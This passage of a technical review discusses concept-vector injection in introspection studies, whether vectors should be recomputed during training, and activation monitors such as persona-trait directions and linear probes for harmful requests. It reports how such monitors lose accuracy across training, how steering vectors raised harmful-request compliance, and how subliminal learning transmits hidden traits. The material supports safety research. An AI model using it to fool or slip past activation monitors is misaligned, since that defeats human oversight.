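The first term is the effect of the weights on how the model processes a given vector, and the second is their effect through changes to the vector itself. Thompson and colleagues stored the vectors and reused them for 50 steps, so each update treated them as constants and left out the second term. The vectors could still become longer or easier to tell apart, but only as a side effect.

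The validation loss depended on recomputed vectors, so using it to choose when to stop training could favour a checkpoint whose vectors happened to be easier to report. This effect is probably small because there were only a few checkpoints to choose from.

The pressure would be much stronger if a researcher recomputed the vectors within each step and included the second term. Training would then reward the earlier layers for making concepts easy to report. It might lengthen the vectors or move the vectors for similar nouns apart, possibly impairing the model's ordinary use of those concepts. Scaling every vector to the same length would rule out lengthening as a solution, but training could still move the vectors for similar nouns apart.

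Researchers could check for such changes by comparing the vectors' lengths and pairwise cosine similarities before and after training. If the vectors for "car" and "truck" were much less similar after training, part of the improvement in naming might come from the vectors being easier to tell apart. This can't happen with fixed vectors, which is an advantage of the simpler method.

### What the other training studies did

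Rivera and Africa used fixed vectors. When they repeated training with five random seeds, they computed the vectors once and used them for every seed. Each seed produces a different adapter, so these vectors can't have come from the adapted weights.

Their training set had 3,000 examples with an injection, 3,000 without one and 828 multiple-choice questions. They added an equal number of ordinary instructions with ordinary answers to preserve the model's general abilities. These may also have limited how far the vectors drifted, since "Tell me about bread" is an ordinary instruction. Thompson and colleagues describe no such examples, so their vectors may have been more likely to drift.

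The ordinary examples didn't prevent all unwanted changes. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before training and 23% afterwards, without any injection.

*Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same researchers, followed a similar plan. It extracted vectors from DeepSeek 7B, trained the model on 40 concepts and then tested it on 20 others. It describes extraction as a stage before training and mentions no recomputation. The trained model detected and named 85% of the new concepts at the best strength. Its success rate across all strengths was 0.4% before training.

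Hahami and colleagues trained their models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Each pass through the data used 100 of 950 concepts, with ten examples per concept and one update for every eight examples, for a total of 125 updates per pass, or 375 over three passes. They don't state in the paper whether they recomputed the vectors.

Old vectors may not matter much for this task. The model has to find the altered sentence, which it can do without knowing whether the vector still represents "trumpets". Many injections were also in early layers, where few trained weights can affect the vectors. Old vectors could be a bigger problem in the version of the training that also asked for the concept's name. The paper reports how well the model trained that way located injections and compared their strengths, but not how often it named the concept correctly.

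### What success with fixed vectors would imply

Fixed vectors don't seem to prevent high accuracy. The Gemma 2 9B model that Rivera and Africa trained with fixed vectors detected 95% of injections and named 85% of the concepts on ten everyday nouns, such as "violin" and "bicycle". Thompson and colleagues recomputed their vectors and reached 100% for detection and 84.6% for naming. But the comparison isn't a fair test of recomputation, because the models, nouns and prompts differ, and Rivera and Africa injected at a strength of 4 instead of 1.

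High accuracy with fixed vectors can have two explanations. The model's concept vectors may have barely changed during training, in which case the model is naming its current concepts and recomputing the vectors would have made almost no difference. Or they may have changed a lot, and the model has learned to decode the original model's concepts.

Success on new nouns shows that the model hasn't just memorised a list of vectors and names, but it doesn't settle which explanation is right. If training changes all the concept vectors in a similar way, for example by rotating them together, a model that learns to decode the old vectors for 500 concepts could apply the same rule to the old vector for a new one.

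One result suggests that vectors computed before training can remain effective afterwards. Rivera and Africa used the original Qwen 2.5 32B to compute a vector for complying with harmful requests, then injected it into the trained model. At the highest strength, it raised compliance from 23% to 55%. In the original model, the same vector raised compliance from 1% to 19%. However, this vector is for a behaviour rather than a noun, and its steering effect doesn't show that it matches the trained model's current representation.

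Testing on recomputed vectors would be more informative, even if the researcher trained the model on fixed ones. For Thompson and colleagues' 50 test nouns, this takes only 150 short prompts, including the control nouns. If the model named the recomputed vectors as accurately as the old ones, the worry about "car" would no longer apply to that model, and there would be little reason to recompute the vectors during training. If it named only the old vectors well, its high score would mostly measure how well it had learned to read an earlier model's representations.

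## How can results be compared when each model has its own vectors?

Researchers can compare models that each have their own concept vectors by testing both sets of vectors in both models. If they test each model only with its own vectors, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the vectors. If they use only one model's vectors for both, those vectors may fit the other model poorly.

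### Testing both sets of vectors in both models

Suppose that a model names 10% of injected concepts before training and 60% afterwards, and that the researchers recomputed the vectors in between. Two more tests help to explain the gain: injecting the recomputed vectors into the original model, and injecting the old vectors into the trained model. Here are four invented sets of results, all with the same 10% and 60%:

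| What training did | Old weights, old vectors | Old weights, recomputed vectors | New weights, old vectors | New weights, recomputed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model better at naming concepts | 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Made the vectors easier to name | 10% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Taught the model mainly to name the old vectors | 10% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Left each model able to use only its own vectors | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

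If the model has improved, training raises the rate by 50 points with either set of vectors. If only the vectors have changed, perhaps by becoming longer or less alike, the original model names the recomputed ones as well as the trained model does. A model that learned mainly to name the old vectors would score 90% in a study with fixed vectors, which would overstate how well it names its current concepts.

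If the whole residual stream were rotated, each model's vectors would work only in that model, so the extra tests couldn't show what caused the gain. In the earlier example of a rotated model, the "bread" vector raised the score for "bread" by 5 in the model it came from and by 0 in the other.

Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose the four rates, in the order of the table, are 10%, 20%, 80% and 60%. Training adds 70 percentage points with the old vectors but only 40 with the recomputed ones. The original model does slightly better with the recomputed vectors, while the trained model does better with the old ones. Because the measured improvement depends on which vectors are used, a researcher should report both gains.

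The nouns, prompts and layer should be the same in all four tests. With 50 nouns, a rate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the results noun by noun makes the test more sensitive.

With more than two models, the table has a row for each source of vectors and a column for each model that receives them. Sinii and colleagues made such tables for their trained mathematics vectors. They reported relative gains, which make the receiving models easier to compare but don't show how much each model gained from its own vectors. A relative gain of 0.5 could mean 2 points in one model and 20 in another.

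### What the introspection studies compare

No introspection study appears to have published all four results for noun vectors. Thompson and colleagues recomputed all the vectors before each test, so they tested each model with its own vectors. The rise in naming from 0% to 84.6% is probably too large for a change in the vectors to explain, but smaller differences are harder to interpret.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also takes each vector from the version of the model that receives it. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at strength 2, while the false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The base model reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

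False positives come from trials without a vector, so a change in the vectors can't explain a change in the false positive rate. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the detection rate was 11.5 points below the false positive rate after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 9.8 points above it after later training on pairs of better and worse answers. False positives fell to almost zero between these stages, so at least part of the improvement must come from a change in the model. The earlier version might still detect the later version's vectors better than its own.

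Rivera and Africa used both designs to test whether models trained to detect injections can also resist them. In one test, they asked 150 factual questions and injected vectors for plausible wrong answers. They computed separate vectors with the adapter off and on, then scaled them all to the typical length of a concept vector. Averaged over six strengths, Gemma 2 9B gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% afterwards. The rate also rose in the other four models, by 4.3 to 13.6 percentage points. The trained models' vectors may point more directly towards the wrong answers, which could explain some of these increases.

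In the test with harmful requests, both versions of Qwen 2.5 32B received the same vector. It raised compliance more in the trained version, so the larger effect must come from the changed weights, not from a difference between vectors. This result doesn't settle the cause in the factual test, which used different questions and vectors.

### Matching strengths across models

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same injection strength in two models. Suppose that a concept vector has length 5 in the original model and 8 in the trained one, and that typical activations have lengths 10 and 20. The common ways of matching strengths then give different injections:

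| What the researcher keeps the same | Length added to the original model | Length added to the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw strength (4 in both) | 20, or 2 times the activation | 32, or 1.6 times the activation |
| Length of the injection | 20, or 2 times the activation | 20, or 1 times the activation |
| Length relative to the activation | 20, or 2 times the activation | 40, or 2 times the activation |

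At the same raw strength, the trained model gets an injection that is longer but smaller relative to its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses raw vectors, so this could affect its comparisons between versions of a model.

Rubin and colleagues compared seven checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 32B with the released base model. For each checkpoint and layer, they recomputed the concept vectors and the typical activation length, then matched the vectors' lengths relative to that typical length.

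Rivera and Africa's factual test shows that injections of matched length can still disrupt two models differently. At the highest strength, 55% of answers from the original Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent, while models trained to detect injections stayed fluent. An incoherent answer can't count as the intended wrong answer, so the trained models may seem more susceptible partly because their answers stay readable.

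The choice of layer and strength can also favour one checkpoint. Rubin and colleagues used the layer and strength at which the released model best identified the sentence they had altered. At that setting, the released model was right 89.6% of the time, while the checkpoint after 8.4 billion training tokens was right 11.1% of the time, which is chance level. The early checkpoint might have done better at another layer or strength. A fairer comparison would choose the best setting for each checkpoint on separate data, or report the results for every setting.

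A low score could also mean that the injection had too little effect to detect. To check this, Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each checkpoint's activations. At the early checkpoint, the classifier found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, so the injection had a clearly detectable effect that the model did not report.

Half of the injections by Rubin and colleagues used random directions, which don't depend on the model's weights. They report the results for these together with those for the other vectors. Using the same random directions at every checkpoint would keep the vectors constant across the comparison, but it would only test whether the model can locate a disturbance.

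### Comparing readings

Changes in the vectors can also affect a comparison in which nobody injects anything. Thompson and colleagues tested whether introspection training improves a model's control over its own activations. They asked each model to copy a sentence about an old photograph, and told it either to think about a noun or not to think about it while writing. Their measure for a noun c is

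D(c) = (1/m) · the sum over all m tokens of [cos(Pᵢ, v(c)) − cos(Nᵢ, v(c))]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, Pᵢ is the activation at token i when the model should think about the noun, and Nᵢ is the activation when it shouldn't. Both prompts mention the noun, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of just reading the word. The effect size is D(c) divided by the standard deviation of D over the 50 test nouns.

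Compared with the untrained model, control was slightly better after detection training (p = 0.12) and slightly worse when the model was also trained to name concepts (p = 0.06). Neither change was statistically significant. The reported test statistics, 758 and 478, match one-sided tests in the direction of each change. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.25 and 0.12, which are weaker evidence for either change.

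Each model's score used vectors recomputed for that model, so the score could change even if the model's activations while copying the sentence did not. In the running example, the "bread" vector is (0, 3, 4). If the activation at one token is (10, 2, 3) with the instruction to think about bread and (10, 1, 1) with the opposite instruction, the cosine similarities with the "bread" vector are 0.34 and 0.14, a difference of 0.20.

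Suppose that training changes the control average from (10, 1, 1) to (10, 1, 5) and leaves the other activations unchanged. The recomputed "bread" vector is (0, 3, 0), the cosine similarities are 0.19 and 0.10, and their difference falls to 0.09. The model seems to have lost more than half of its control, although only the baseline has changed.

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for changes that shrink every noun's score by the same factor, as a longer shared offset roughly would. It doesn't correct for changes that affect some nouns more than others. It can also create a difference. If the average D stays at 0.02 while the standard deviation falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the average effect size doubles from 1 to 2. Reporting D alongside the effect size would make this visible.

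Testing both sets of vectors takes especially little compute for readings, because researchers can save the activations from both models and compute cosine similarities with the old and the recomputed vectors without running the sentences again. If the trained model's score differs from the original's only with the recomputed vectors, the change in the vectors is the likely cause.

### Old vectors as a fixed reference

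An old vector is right for measuring how far a model has moved from its starting point, because a recomputed vector would move with the model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used one to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model with the instruction "You love cats" writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any sequences that hint at cats and train a "student", which starts from the same weights, on 10,000 of the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

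The reference vector was the untrained model's average activation with the cat instruction minus its average with a neutral one. At each checkpoint in the first 1,000 training steps, the student's movement was its average activation minus the untrained model's on the same prompts. The cosine similarity between this movement and the reference vector rose steadily during training. For students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

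A recomputed reference vector could have been misleading here. If the student already prefers cats under a neutral instruction, adding the cat instruction may change its activations less, so the recomputed vector could shrink as the student acquires the trait.

Movement along a vector may accompany the new behaviour without causing it, so Blank and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They computed the average shift that training caused in the student's activations, then reset the part of the activations along that direction to its value in the untrained model. This removed more than half of the acquired preference. In another test, they removed the reference vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

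Persona vectors are directions for character traits. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used them to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from single traits to seven directions, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. Its aim was to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, leads a model to give harmful answers on other subjects.

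Nghiem and colleagues computed each direction once, before fine-tuning. They used five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it, each with 30 questions, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. Every 10 training steps, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction. Typical activation lengths differed by a factor of about 80 between models, so they divided the movement by the length of the model's original average activation.

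A regression then estimated the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The researchers fitted it on runs with four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints from runs with three other datasets. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest.

Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other, so the amount of movement alone wasn't enough to tell them apart. The researchers could distinguish such runs by using all seven numbers together. The regression may need refitting for other kinds of training. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the movement levelled off by step 10, so its size no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

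### Monitors carried from one checkpoint to the next

The choice between old and recomputed directions also arises for monitors that read activations. Many of these are linear probes, which score an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model trained from the same base model.

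The training prompts included harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". The AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The direction from harmless to harmful requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

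If rotation were the only change, the old probes would have kept 82–86% of the separation between the two groups in the reasoning models, but they kept 88–98%. Activations can change a lot in directions perpendicular to a probe's weights without affecting its scores.

A stable AUC doesn't guarantee that an alarm with a fixed threshold still works. If training adds the same constant to every activation, all the scores shift equally, so the ranking of requests and the AUC stay the same. But many harmless requests may then exceed the threshold. Checking the threshold on harmless requests after each update would reveal this.

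Old probes don't always stay accurate as a model trains. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while reinforcement learning trained the model on a coding task. The score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, so recomputing a direction can't always restore a monitor's accuracy.

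Results can also depend on the kind of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. One kind kept an AUC of about 0.75 from step 200,000 to the final checkpoint, while another kind's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

*Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions. Probes trained on one version worked almost as well on the other when they read the tokens of a text, but less well when they read the last token, where the model forms its answer. Noun vectors come from the last token, so they may transfer less well than probes that read the text.

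### When models can't exchange vectors

A vector from one model isn't useful in a model from a different family. The two models' activations may have different numbers of entries, and even when the numbers match, a given entry doesn't mean the same thing in both. Blank and colleagues exchanged text between models instead. They computed vectors for four animals and six emotions in Qwen 2.5 7B and OLMo 3 7B, and had each model generate text with each trait. They then measured how well each model predicted both models' text, with and without its own vector for the trait.

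The vectors improved predictions most reliably for text from the same model. OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's number sequences. Vectors with the same label can therefore have different effects in different models, even when each model uses its own.
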